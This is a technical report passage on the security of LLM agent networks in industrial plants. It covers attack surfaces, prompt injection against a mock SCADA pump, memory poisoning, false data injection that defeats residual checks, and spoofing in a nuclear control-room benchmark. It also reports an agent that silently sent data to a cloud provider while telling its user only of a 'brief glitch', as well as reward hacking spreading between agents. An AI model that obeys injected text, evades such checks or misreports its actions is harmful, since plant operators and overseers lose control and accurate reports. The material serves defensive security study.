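| Zones keep untrusted traffic out | Barriers to direct access, and limits on what a hijacked agent can reach | Separation between zones that share one gateway or one central agent | Text that complies with a conduit's rules and still changes what the agent does |
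| Authenticated commands are intended | Exclusion of outsiders, and the option to block one account | The account as evidence of what a person wanted | Valid commands that no authorised person meant to give |
| Damage takes rare knowledge | The difficulty of linked processes and independent safety equipment | The time and expertise needed to learn a protocol or a simple process | A plant agent that gives its hijacker tools, descriptions and live readings |

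## Attack surface: the channels through which an agent network can be reached

A system's attack surface is the set of points where an unauthorized person could read, alter or block something. In a plant's agent network, it includes the text that the agents read as well as the machines and connections around them.

### One order's way through the factory

In the simulated factory that Köhle and colleagues built, a customer might order a plate with five blocks. In the peer-to-peer arrangement, each agent's standing instructions contain its part of the order. In a working plant, the order would probably arrive from production software or by email, perhaps with a drawing attached.

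The state tracker builds its snapshot of the factory from events that arrive through the MQTT broker, which also carries each agent's list of permitted tools. On every turn, software sends the agent's whole context, including the snapshot, to the model endpoint, which is the network address where a model accepts text and returns a reply. In the simulation, a program called Ollama provided the endpoint on a local workstation.

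The LLM returns a tool call to the plate dispenser's agent. The agent's MCP server translates it into an OPC UA method call, the module puts a plate on the belt, and the result returns the same way. The agent moves the plate along and messages the assembly agent through the broker. The assembly agent inserts the blocks, and if a magazine is empty, it requests a refill and waits for an operator to confirm it. Inspection and delivery follow the same pattern. Each agent accumulates a history of messages and results that informs its later decisions.

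The order therefore depends on seven channels. The entries on who could reach them are judgements about a typical plant, not measurements.

| Channel | What it contributes to the order | Who could plausibly reach it | Main property at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telemetry and tag names | Inspection results, plate positions, names of variables | An intruder on the control network, or a contractor with remote access | Integrity |
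| Documents and emails | The order, drawings, work instructions | Customers, suppliers and anyone who can send an email | Integrity, and confidentiality if the agent can reply |
| Tool descriptions and MCP servers | The text that explains each skill, and the calls themselves | The server's developer, an insider, or an intruder on the same network | Integrity |
| Message broker | Agents' messages, factory events, lists of permitted tools | Any client with a password for the broker, or any client at all if it needs none | All three |
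| Shared memory | The factory snapshot and records of earlier work | Any agent or program that can write to it | Integrity and confidentiality |
| Model endpoint | Every context and every reply | The model's provider, or an intruder who takes over the server or a gateway to it | Confidentiality and availability |
| Software and model supply chain | The code and model weights that process the order | Publishers of packages and models, and the firm that installed the system | Integrity first, then the other two |

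### Readings and documents

An intruder on a control network can often alter a reading without defeating any encryption. Plants may run OPC UA unencrypted for performance or compatibility, according to *An Experimental Study of Machine Learning-Based Intrusion Detection for OPC UA* (2026). Modbus has had a secured version only since 2018. Adoption of that version remains limited because industrial equipment stays in service for so long, as *Secure Data Bridging in Industry 4.0* (2026) explains.

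Some industrial equipment can be reached from the internet. Censys, a company that scans the internet for exposed systems, counted about 134,000 industrial hosts in its *2026 State of the Internet* (2026), roughly 70% of them on consumer and mobile networks. Attackers use Censys and a similar service to find exposed Siemens PLCs, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs*.

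Once inside a network, an attacker may also be able to pose as a device. In Booz Allen's laboratory, an attacker's agent noticed that a protective relay, which trips breakers when it senses an electrical fault, was sending the same unanswered request once a second. Help Net Security reports that the agent worked out how to impersonate the device the relay was trying to reach, which could have let the agent listen in and, under the right conditions, take control.

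A text field can contain an instruction to an agent, whereas a numerical reading can only mislead it about the process. Two of the four variables that Hofmann and colleagues connected to language models were text fields. Tag names are also text, but an attacker who can rename tags usually has engineering access and could reprogram the PLC directly. Tag names are a greater risk when a supplier delivers a machine with its tags already named.

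Documents and emails are the easiest channel to reach because a plant has to accept them from outsiders. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, treats the malicious content provider as a separate type of attacker, one who controls a web page or PDF that the agent may read and needs no account on the agent system. An attacker who takes over a supplier's email account can send malicious content under a name the plant already trusts.

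### Tool descriptions and MCP servers

Agents in the Siemens factory get information about a machine only through its MCP server, so whoever controls the server decides what its tools actually do. A tool described as an inspection could skip the inspection and report a pass.

*Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways to gain that control. A developer can publish a useful server and change its tools after people have installed it. An attacker can also register a server that imitates a trusted one, or tamper with an installer or an update.

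Many MCP servers are open to the internet. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* counted 12,520 reachable services on 28 April 2026 and noted that the protocol does not require authentication by default. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, confirmed 640 such servers in July 2026 and tested 414 of them for weaknesses. Of the 414 tested, 380 (91.8%) did not use OAuth, a standard way for a service to check what a caller may do.

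That percentage overstates how open the servers were, since some required another credential, such as a fixed token. In the one scan that counted fully open servers, 106 of 464 let anyone call their tools. Padilla also found 68 reportable vulnerabilities and signs of poisoned tool descriptions on 47 servers. One of the checks flags any tool definition that changes without notice, so careless updates may account for some of the 47.

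These servers are a poor sample of those used in industry. Three days after that scan, 193 of the 464 had disappeared, which suggests that many were experiments. A plant would also normally keep its MCP servers on an internal network. Those internal servers may still have similar weaknesses in their code. Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All* estimates that 600 to 1,650 of more than 19,000 public MCP server repositories contain exploitable flaws. An intruder who already has access to a plant's network could use such a flaw against an internal server.

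The security company OX Security found that, in MCP's official code, a setting for starting a local server accepts and runs any operating-system command, even if no server starts. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* reports that OX's researchers used this to run commands on six official services of companies with paying customers. Anthropic replied that this was not a valid vulnerability because the user has to approve the change, and it holds developers responsible for securing their own code. Whoever is right, anyone who can edit that setting in a plant can take over the computer the agent runs on.

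A contributor to the SANS Internet Storm Center examined two weeks of logs from a small web server and found systematic scanning for MCP servers, AI configuration files and exposed model endpoints, although the server hosted none of these.

### Models and the software around them

The model endpoint receives more information about a plant than any other channel. In the Siemens tests, input, mostly the factory's state and the agents' history, made up 92% to 98% of all tokens. Köhle and colleagues ran their model locally, which kept such information in the building. With a cloud model, the provider receives it on every turn, and an outage at the provider stops every agent that has no substitute.

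Companies often place a gateway between their agents and several cloud models. LiteLLM, a common one, stores the keys to a customer's model accounts, and hackers have been exploiting a flaw that gives access to its database without a login, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The publication also cites a Censys count of more than 294,000 internet addresses associated with AI services in early 2026, up from 183,000 in October 2025. Hackers have also exploited four of the 18 vulnerabilities found since 2024 in Langflow, a tool for building agents.

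The model may be compromised before it reaches the plant. *Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry* (2026) gives the example of an aerospace company that trained a model further on maintenance logs from several vendors, after which the model began to play down turbine overheating alerts. The paper does not name the company or provide data, so the example is an illustration rather than a documented case.

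Attackers can also reach an agent network through small suppliers. A breach of Micro-Comm, which makes control systems for American water utilities, became public in August 2026. The thieves offered the company's data for sale at $30,000. According to experts quoted in Global Security Mag's *FBI investigates newly disclosed breach of U.S. water technology supplier*, the data includes product diagrams and customers' configurations, and AI could help a buyer match customers to weaknesses. The breach involved no agents, and the FBI considers it opportunistic ransomware. But a supplier that installs agents would hold similar information about them, and possibly have remote access to them.

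### The message broker

The broker in the Siemens factory carries the agents' messages, the events used to build the factory snapshot and the lists of permitted tools. A client that could publish to all of the broker's topics could send an agent false requests, falsify the snapshot and give the agent a false list of permitted tools.

Shadowserver, which scans the internet daily for MQTT brokers without authentication, warns in its *Open MQTT Report* that outsiders may be able to read such a broker's messages or even publish their own. MQTT's standard port is unencrypted, so messages can leak even from a broker that requires a password. *A Protocol-Aware P4 Pipeline for MQTT Security and Anomaly Mitigation* (2026) cites a figure of more than 47,000 publicly accessible brokers without authentication.

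#### An experiment with agents in a home

In *Systems-Level Attack Surface of Edge Agent Deployments on IoT*, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) studied language-model agents that rely on such a broker. Their testbed was a home-automation system in daily use. A Mac mini ran the broker and an orchestrator agent, an Android phone ran a second agent, and a small Intel computer ran a third, which operated lights, switches, sensors and a camera. Only devices on a private encrypted network could reach the broker.

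All 100 ordinary commands carried a sender's name, a time and an identification number. The researchers then sent a message with no sender's name, a message under another agent's name, a copy of an old command and a command published directly to a safety-critical topic. The broker accepted all four. It does not check the sender's name, which is text that the sender supplies. Encrypting the network does not solve this, because a rogue agent or a stolen phone is already inside it.

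Zhan and colleagues timed 150 commands sent to lights. A command took 117 milliseconds on average to change a light and return a confirmation, and 95% took no more than 152 milliseconds, which is too fast for a person to intervene. They argue that an automatic monitor could still stop a door lock, which takes about half a second to move, or a motorised valve, which takes one to two seconds. A solid-state relay, which switches in under 5 milliseconds, would be too fast to stop. These are estimates, because they did not time these devices or build the monitor.

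Although the researchers had not planned it, the forgeries led the orchestrator to treat all MQTT traffic as suspect and refuse genuine commands from its operator, who had to restore trust through the messaging service Telegram. An attacker could therefore make an agent unavailable even with forgeries that the agent recognises as fake.

The agents also had no common memory. Each one pieced together its own version of a task from messages, and the versions diverged within minutes. The fix was a shared, version-controlled record that shows who changed what. The record makes conflicts visible, but it also gives an attacker a single place to plant content that every agent will later read.

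To test a loss of connection, the researchers switched off the phone's Wi-Fi, forcing it to switch to a USB link. The first message got through after 35.7 seconds, of which restoring the network took 33.6 seconds. MQTT reconnected in about 9 milliseconds when tested separately. During the gap, the phone's agent could neither receive commands nor publish a log of its actions, so an attacker who can disrupt Wi-Fi can prevent anyone from supervising it during that time. The USB link is mainly a developers' tool, and a phone that switched to a mobile network would probably reconnect sooner.

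The last test concerned confidentiality. In a ten-minute session with 280 operations, no device traffic left the private network. The researchers then sent the phone's agent 109 kilobytes of sensor data, more than its local model could hold. The agent software passed the job to Anthropic's cloud service without notifying anyone. The agent mentioned only a "brief glitch", and the MQTT traffic looked normal, but a network capture showed ten lookups of Anthropic's address, up from none.

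The data went to a model provider rather than to the attacker, but a plant that had promised to keep its data on site would have broken that promise without knowing it. The claim that nothing left the network beforehand applies only to messages, sensor readings and light commands, because the agents' ordinary requests to their models already went to cloud providers.

These results come from one home with three agents, one broker and one private network, and the researchers tested no countermeasures. The timings would differ in a factory with wired computers. The result on forged messages should hold for any broker with similar settings, because it follows from how MQTT works. The experiment left out prompt injection, so it cannot support Zhan and colleagues' conclusion that the layout of a deployment matters more to security than any protection in the model or its prompt.

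### Which attacks need more than one agent

Several of these attacks would work just as well on a single agent. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems and proposes a way to distinguish such attacks from those specific to multi-agent systems. It describes each attack by where the attacker starts, which interactions the attack passes through and what goes wrong as a result.

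The attacker may be outside the system, be an authorised user, control a member agent or control shared infrastructure such as the coordinator. The attack can then pass through six kinds of interaction:

- the admission of new content or members
- messages between agents
- shared state
- delegated authority and the actions taken with it
- group decisions
- monitoring and intervention

The review distinguishes seven resulting risks. Harmful influence may spread beyond its entry point, agents meant to act independently may stop doing so, a group decision may be corrupted, or the group may drift from its authorised goal. Information may also leak between agents, authority may extend beyond its original purpose, and the system may become unavailable.

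For example, a factory's planning agent might read a supplier's document and pass a job based on it to an assembly agent, which carries it out with its own permissions. Each step may pass a local check. The violation shows only when someone traces the action back to the supplier, who had no authority to order it.

Research on these risks is uneven. The review's main evidence includes more than ten works on spread through a group and more than ten on manipulated group decisions, but only one with direct evidence of an attack on availability, which industrial plants usually put first.

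Researchers can test whether an attack depends on multiple agents by removing the interaction between them and running the attack again. If the result stays the same, the weakness comes from the single agent. If the harm becomes less likely or less severe, the interaction amplified it. If the harm disappears, the combination of agents created it. Some harms, such as collusion, cannot be defined for one agent, so researchers have to keep the group and vary how its members interact.

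Few studies compare a group of agents with a single agent. Yang and colleagues examined 44 security evaluations, of which 21 studied effects that one agent might also suffer. Only six of those 21 included a single agent for comparison. The other 15 show that an attack works on a group, but not whether having several agents made the attack worse. Köhle and colleagues' test with defective blocks allows this comparison, although it involved a fault rather than an attack. The orchestrator arrangement greatly amplified the fault, while the peer arrangement did almost as well as the single agent.

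The test can separate two attacks that both end with a defective product leaving the Siemens factory:

- **False inspection report.** An intruder alters the inspection module so that it reports a pass. A single agent in charge of the whole factory would receive the same false report as the inspection agent in a group, and the product would go out either way. The weakness is inherited.
- **Forged message.** The inspection module works correctly, but an intruder on the broker writes to the delivery agent under the inspection agent's name and reports a pass. A single agent would have received the true result from the module itself, so there would be no message to forge. This attack is truly multi-agent.

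The forged message might still fail, because the delivery agent also sees the factory snapshot, which would show the real inspection result. Replacing the group with a single agent would prevent the forged message but not the false inspection report.

### The incident record

As of early December 2026, no attack on an industrial agent network itself appears to have been publicly reported. This is only weak evidence that such networks are safe, because few of them exist, plants do not have to publish every incident, and a hijacked agent's commands can look valid in a machine's log. Attackers can also still get into many plants by easier means.

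In the known cases that involve AI, the attacker used it as a tool. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack* describes an intrusion at a Mexican water utility, reported by Dragos, in which the attacker used Claude to read the SCADA vendor's documentation and compile lists of likely passwords. The attempt to get into the control system failed. The attacker had shown no earlier interest in industrial equipment, so Claude seems to have helped choose the target as well as attack it.

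Attacks that do physical damage remain uncommon and mostly conventional. The security company Waterfall counted 57 cyberattacks with physical effects worldwide in 2025, according to TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes a case in which an intruder forced open refrigeration valves at an Israeli food producer, flooding the compressors with liquid carbon dioxide and destroying them.

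Some conventional attacks would also work against agents. Denis Calderone of the security company Suzu Labs tells Global Security Mag that attackers have disabled safety shutdowns in PLCs while the operators' displays still looked normal. An agent that relied on the same data as those displays would be deceived too.

The closest precedent for the takeover of many connected machines is a February 2026 case in which one man gained remote access to thousands of DJI robot vacuums. Zhan and colleagues put the number at 7,000 and cite the case to show how compromised credentials can give someone control of a whole fleet.

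## Integrity: false instructions and false readings

A false instruction changes an agent's goal. For example, a sentence hidden in a work order could lead the agent to raise the heated tank's target temperature. A false reading, such as a temperature altered from 85 °C to 70 °C, leaves the goal unchanged but gives the agent wrong information about the process.

A reading is false if it does not match the actual state of the process, while an instruction is false if its author had no authority to give it, even if everything it says is accurate. A plant that blocked every false instruction would still be vulnerable to false readings, because a reading can be just a number, such as 70, with no instruction in it for a filter to detect.

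### Why a model can take data for an order

Telephone networks once carried control signals on the same line as voices, so callers could operate the switches by whistling the right tones. A new standard solved this problem in the 1980s by moving the control signals to a separate channel (Schneier, 2024, *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*). Databases had a similar weakness and a similar solution. Programmers can now define the command first and pass outside text separately, so the database never executes that text.

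Language models have no such separation. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a model just predicts the next token from all the text so far. Software puts markers between the standing instructions, the user's request and the results of tool calls, but these markers are part of the same text, and the model has only learned to respond to them. Training can make a model much more likely to follow its operator than an instruction in a PDF, but it cannot guarantee that the model will ignore the PDF's instruction. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and doubts that anyone will ever fix the problem completely.

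The Siemens factory's peer-to-peer arrangement has an extra weakness because peers' messages take the place of a user's instructions. A model trained to favour the user's instructions would probably favour a forged message too.

### An email and a pump

In July 2025, the blogger veganmosfet demonstrated the problem in *From Prompt to Plant Shutdown* by connecting Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to a mock-up of a Siemens SCADA system through a freely available MCP server. The assistant also handled email. When the user asked it to summarise an attached PDF, it wrote a normal summary but also called the tool that writes to a pump's tag, because the PDF contained an instruction that a human reader could not see.

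The assistant should have asked before writing to a tag, but the user, tired of confirming such requests, had clicked "always accept". The MCP server worked as designed, and the attack succeeded because the same assistant could read email from strangers and write to the plant. No pump ran, and the damaged machines in the post are fictional.

In a follow-up that November, *Models, Agents and Prompt Injections*, the same blogger got six models, up to GPT-5, to switch on a mock pump, though the larger ones took more effort.

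### How often newer models resist

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attack attempts against 13 models. About 3% of the attempts succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% for the most resistant model to 8.5% for the least resistant. An attack counted as successful only if it made the agent both take a harmful action and hide it. The entrants could see the agent's whole conversation, which an attacker who emails a factory usually can't.

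Some models have become much harder to fool. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes July 2026 results from a test by the security firm Gray Swan, which measures how often an attacker succeeds within a set number of attempts. Against Claude Opus 5, attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% within 15. The 15-attempt rate was 16.5% for Muse Spark, the most resistant model from another company, and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In a separate test of browser agents, no attack on Opus 5 worked in 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. Anthropic has since described its Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on the general test.

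OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol look much better than Gray Swan's. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that the model scored above 97% on several indirect injection benchmarks. The two results are compatible. If each attempt independently has a 97% chance of failing, an attacker who makes 15 attempts has a 37% chance of succeeding at least once.

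The measured rate also depends on the attacker. GPT-Red, a model OpenAI trained to find injections, succeeded in 84% of scenarios against the older GPT-5.1, while human testers had succeeded in only a small share of the same scenarios. GPT-Red also attacked a real vending machine run by an AI agent, where it cut prices and cancelled another customer's order. OpenAI now trains its newest models against GPT-Red's attacks, which probably explains much of the improvement since GPT-5.1.

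Results are worse for long jobs with broad access. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 40 realistic computing tasks, with instructions planted in files, file names, configuration settings and program output. The attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average, and 41.9% of the time against the most vulnerable model. The average includes some small and very old models, so it overstates the risk for a plant that buys a current one. The more important finding for operators is that no model explicitly refused in more than 1% of runs. When an attack failed, the agent had usually just carried on with its task, so an operator might never learn of the attempt.

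None of these tests used industrial tools, so the rate for an agent that commands a PLC is unknown. A contractor who can file work orders can easily try many times, so even a 0.2% rate is worrying for an action that could ruin a batch. But the contractor may not see how the agent responded, and each failed attempt leaves text that an investigator can find.

### False memories

Some agents store notes between jobs, and an attacker can use these to delay an attack. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) tested assistants that remember facts about their users. The attack works only if the assistant stores a false memory while reading a planted document, then retrieves that memory and acts on it in a later conversation, when the document is no longer present.

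Models differed most in how many false memories they stored. GPT-5.5 stored up to 99.8% of them, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 15 of the 200 meant to change its later actions. Once an assistant had retrieved a false memory, it took the attacker's intended action in 60% to 89% of tests, depending on the model. The full attack, counting all stages, succeeded in up to 66% of tests in which the later task was related to the attacker's goal.

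A document planted by an attacker might lead a maintenance agent to store a note that the tank's temperature sensor has read 5 °C too high since its last calibration. Weeks later, the agent could subtract 5 °C from an accurate reading because of that note. The attack begins with a false instruction to store the note, but the note itself contains no instruction and works like a false reading.

Filters are poor at catching such notes. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) added plainly worded false statements to an agent's memory until they made up 1.2% of it. The agent's accuracy on questions about its stored conversations fell from 85% to 30%. A filter that caught 83% of indirect prompt injections in a separate test rejected none of the 360 false statements, because only their content was wrong. The attack was harder than the 1.2% figure suggests, because it relied on knowing the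 questions in advance and planting three false statements for each. But an attacker could guess many of the questions a maintenance agent has to answer.

### False readings that agree with each other

Control rooms have long checked sensors against one another. Engineers describe the relationship between a process and its sensors as

z = Hx + e

Here x is the true state of the process, z is the list of measurements, and e is the list of their small random errors. The matrix H converts a state into the readings that perfect sensors would show. Software finds the estimate x̂ that best fits the measurements. It then calculates the residuals, r = z − Hx̂, which are the differences between the actual and predicted measurements. A large residual suggests a bad reading.

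In false data injection, an attacker adds an error a to the measurements. Suppose the attacker chooses a = Hc, where c is the change they want in the estimated state. The measurements become

z + Hc = H(x + c) + e

These are exactly the measurements that the sensors would produce if the true state were x + c. The best estimate therefore moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the new residuals are

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂ = r

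The residuals have not changed, so a residual test gives the same result as before the attack, however strict its threshold.

For example, a tank might have two equally accurate level sensors and a true level of 10 metres. The state is one number, the level in metres, and each sensor measures it directly. H is therefore a column of two ones, and the best estimate is the average of the two readings.

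| Situation | Readings | Estimate | Residuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 10, 10 | 10 | 0, 0 |
| Attacker alters both sensors | 12, 12 | 12 | 0, 0 |
| Attacker alters one sensor | 12, 10 | 11 | 1, −1 |

Residuals of 1 and −1 don't always raise an alarm. The usual test divides each residual by the sensor's typical error, squares the results and adds them up. If the typical error is 0.5 metres, the sum is 8, which is above the limit of about 6.6 that gives 1% false alarms. If the typical error is 1 metre, the sum is 2 and the false reading raises no alarm. An alarm also doesn't show which sensor is wrong.

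A third sensor helps only if the attacker controls no more than one of the three. If the attacker makes two sensors read 12 while the accurate one reads 10, the estimate is 11.33 and the accurate sensor has the largest residual, so software that discards the worst-fitting reading would discard the only true one.

The attacker needs to know how the sensor readings are related and to control enough of the sensors. If a quantity has only one sensor and nothing else depends on it, controlling that sensor is enough, because no other reading can contradict a false value. Power grids with a lot of solar generation come close to this. In *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, Qianxue Xia (2026) simulated a local grid with 26 solar installations and little independent data for checking their reported output. For a typical installation, only about 1% of an error in its reported power showed up in that reading's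 own residual.

Xia's simulated attacker could alter all the data from the solar installations. The attack typically changed reported voltages by no more than about half a percent and barely changed the test statistic. An automatic safety check that relied on the same data approved 95% of unsafe requests.

### Whether a language model's cross-checking helps

A language model that receives only the readings 12 and 12 cannot tell that the level is 10 metres, because a tank that really is at 12 metres would produce the same input. The model needs other evidence, such as a flow meter on the inlet pipe. If the level reading has risen by 2 metres but the meter shows no inflow, something is wrong. To stay hidden, the attacker has to falsify the flow meter as well. The agents in the Siemens factory likewise noticed silent faults only when other information contradicted a machine's report.

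Xia tested how well agents use such evidence. Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 had to decide whether solar installations on the simulated grid could export more power without pushing the voltage too high. The agents could check the estimated state of the grid, which the attacker had falsified, and smart meters, which the attacker could not alter. They could also try out part of a change and measure its effect.

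A simple script that trusted the estimate approved every unsafe request. Xia expected the agents to fail the same way, but none of their decisions on 174 unsafe requests caused a violation. The agents read the smart meters in 89% to 100% of runs without being told to. When the meters showed higher voltages than the estimate, they reduced the request, rejected it or passed it to a human.

This is good evidence that current models can use independent data, but weaker evidence that they would look for it in a real plant, because Xia's setup listed the meters as a tool and labelled every result with its source. The agents' caution also led them to allow only 68% to 76% of the requested power when the data was accurate and the request was safe.

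The cross-checking sometimes failed when Xia added a note, supposedly from the company that manages the solar installations, saying that verification was not required. Haiku approved two of 29 unsafe requests without reading a meter. Sonnet approved one after reading twelve meters, all at the installations that would export power rather than where the grid model predicted the largest voltage rise. Opus approved none. These numbers are small, but they show how an attacker can combine the two attacks by using a false instruction to stop the agent from checking a false reading.

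Errors in the plant's own records caused more trouble. Some records listed a solar installation on the wrong phase (the wrong one of the grid's three supply wires). The smart meters were accurate but had the same wrong labels, so they could not fully expose the mistake. Out of 23 unsafe requests, Haiku caused four violations, Sonnet one and Opus none. With written instructions on how to verify a request, the counts were one, four and two respectively, which is no clear improvement.

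Requesting fresh readings from the falsified channel does not help either. An automatic check that did this still approved 94% of unsafe requests, because the attacker supplied the same false values again.

### Attacks on a simulated nuclear control room

Xia's attacker sent at most one note, whereas the attackers in *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) keep trying and adapt to the replies. The benchmark simulates a nuclear control room staffed by five language-model agents: a senior reactor operator with final authority, a reactor operator, a turbine operator, a field operator and a safety adviser. A simple program that stands in for a human must approve actions with a large effect.

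The simulator tracks six critical safety functions, the basic conditions that keep a nuclear plant safe, and ends a run as soon as the plant loses one. It detects the loss from the plant's state, so the result does not depend on another model's evaluation of the conversation.

The attacker, also a language model, can pose as a colleague, a supplier, or an outsider such as a regulator, or it can send messages through a compromised assistant that the operators consult. It has up to ten turns and receives a short summary of the team's response after each. It cannot alter sensor values or write directly to the team's internal channel. The benchmark therefore tests false instructions and false claims in messages, but not false data injection.

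The researchers replayed 149 recorded attacks against four models, each of which played all five roles. They also ran 574 sessions with newly generated attacks against each of two models. The table gives the share of sessions in which the plant lost a safety function.

| Model | Replayed attacks | New attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.7% | 37.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 11.4% | 23.7% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 11.4% | Not tested |
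| Gemma 4 26B | 12.1% | Not tested |

The replayed attacks do not show which model is safest. Only five sessions separate the best and worst models, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which did best against the recordings, did worse than GPT-5.4 mini against new attacks. A recording cannot adapt to what the team says. The two sets of sessions differ in other ways, but the higher rates for new attacks suggest that replays understate the danger from a live attacker.

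Fifty of the 149 recordings defeated at least one model, and none defeated all four. Lee and colleagues conclude that a panel of different models, each with a veto, could in principle have blocked all fifty. This is a best case, since a real attacker could craft messages to defeat every model on the panel.

Impersonating someone in authority was the most effective strategy in the new attacks, with success rates of 37.8% against GPT-5.4 mini and 54.2% against Claude Haiku 4.5. Building up gradually to a harmful request was the second most effective. Both strategies use messages that resemble ordinary workplace requests rather than hidden text, and both also deceive people.

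Adding a safety adviser did not always help. In one configuration with all the other protections on, the adviser cut the loss rate for GPT-5.4 mini from 20.8% to 1.4%. For Claude Haiku 4.5, it raised the rate from 33.3% to 43.1%, because the adviser approved many of the fake authorities' requests. Each figure comes from about 72 sessions, so the exact sizes of these changes are uncertain. But an adviser that runs on the same model as the operators is likely to share their weaknesses.

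These rates should not be applied to a real nuclear plant. The simulator is text-based and simplified, with no detailed reactor physics, and no human operators took part. Lee and colleagues ran each model with a single random seed, and some of the recorded attacks originally targeted one particular model. All four models were small or mid-sized, and a stronger one might resist the attacks better.

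### A label that is both a reading and an instruction

Some text in a plant is both a reading and an instruction. For example, a tank might have an alarm labelled "High level: stop feed pump". When the level is high, the label correctly describes the tank, and the engineer who wrote it also meant it as an order. An agent that ignores every order in its data could let the tank overflow, but if it obeys them all, anyone who can edit a label can give it orders.

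*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls jobs like this context-dependent tasks, because the agent has to decide what to do from what it observes. It found that many defences score well on existing benchmarks by suppressing such observations, but do badly when an agent needs them. None of the eight defences tested was trustworthy, useful and fast at the same time.

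An attacker could exploit the alarm in several ways:

- **A false level.** An intruder raises the level reading and leaves the label alone. The alarm appears with its authorised text, and the agent stops the pump for no reason. This is a false reading, and a filter for hidden instructions would find nothing.
- **A rewritten label.** The level really is high, but an intruder has changed the label so that it tells the agent to keep the pump running. This is a false instruction attached to a true reading.
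- **An accurate label with an unauthorised order.** A supplier delivers a machine whose label correctly reports a clogged filter and also tells the reader to switch off an alarm. Every fact in the label is true, but the supplier has no authority over the plant's alarms. This is also a false instruction.

False instructions and false readings are still different attacks, but sorting text into data and orders is not enough to tell them apart. The plant has to check separately whether the reading matches the process and whether the label's author is authorized to order that particular action, because the wording alone cannot establish either.

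David C recommends that an agent's privileges drop to those of whoever supplied the information it is processing. This works well for a stranger's email, but applied literally to a level sensor, it would prevent the agent from responding to any alarm, because the sensor has no authority over the pump. Karunanidhi measured a similar drawback in agent memory. Giving much more weight to trusted sources raised accuracy under attack from 32% to 70% when most of the untrusted text was harmless, but accuracy fell to 4% when the correct answers came from untrusted sources.

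For known alarms, engineers can decide in advance which actions each one permits and send the agent a code instead of the text. The agent can then stop the pump without following instructions in the label. This doesn't work for free-text maintenance notes or unlisted faults, and handling these is a large part of the reason for using an agent.

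## Spread: how one compromised agent affects the others

A hijacked agent does more harm if other agents act on what it sends them. For example, an agent that can only write maintenance reports cannot open the heated tank's steam valve, but another agent may read those reports and raise the target temperature. How far the harm spreads depends largely on how the receiving agents decide which information to accept and whose instructions to follow.

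### Crashed, mistaken, persuaded and Byzantine agents

Suppose six agents each estimate the temperature of a tank, which is about 71 °C, and exchange their estimates. A crashed agent sends nothing, and the other agents can detect the missing message. A mistaken agent follows the rules but miscalculates and sends everyone 75. A persuaded agent works properly but has accepted a false claim from another source, perhaps that the sensor reads 5 °C too high, so it sends everyone 66.

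A Byzantine agent can send anything, such as 150 to one neighbour and 71 to another. The name comes from a 1982 puzzle by Leslie Lamport and colleagues, in which generals have to agree on a plan although some of them are traitors. A broken agent can also behave this way without any malice. *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) uses "malicious" for a more limited type, which has to send the same value to all its neighbours. That limit is realistic where agents publish to one MQTT topic, but not where they message one another separately.

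A neighbour often cannot tell from one message which kind of agent sent it. Control theorists therefore plan for the Byzantine case and assume at most F Byzantine agents. A method that withstands F Byzantine agents also withstands F mistaken ones. This approach suits persuasion less well, because a persuaded agent can persuade others, which may push the number of unreliable agents past F in the middle of a job.

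### Messages, records and authority

A compromised agent can affect others most directly by sending them messages that they accept. Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) found in *The Dark Side of LLMs* that models that had refused a harmful command from a user or a document would carry it out when it came from another agent.

Many newer models are harder to persuade. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave one agent in a six-agent programming team a cause to promote and let it only send messages. Claude Haiku 4.5 agents took up whale conservation and started a project on it. A harmful cause, AI dominance over humans, spread among agents using Gemini 3 Flash or DeepSeek V3.2, but not among those using GPT-5.4 or Claude. A brief warning in the standing instructions made agents almost immune.

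One agent can influence another through a shared record, such as a maintenance log, a factory snapshot or a memory file, even if they never exchange a message. The programming agents wrote the cause into their memory files, so it could return after software cleared their contexts. Yang and colleagues point out that researchers have studied recovery much less than spread, although false notes and inherited permissions can outlast the agent that started the trouble.

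When a compromise spreads through delegated authority, the receiving agent only has to accept an order, as the assembly agent did when it carried out a job based on a supplier's document. It does not have to believe anything false. An agent's behaviour can also affect who gets the work. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, found that an orchestrator may favour cheating agents when it assigns programming tasks, even though it does not cheat itself. In a plant, an agent that always reports success might similarly be given more jobs.

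### Discarding extreme values

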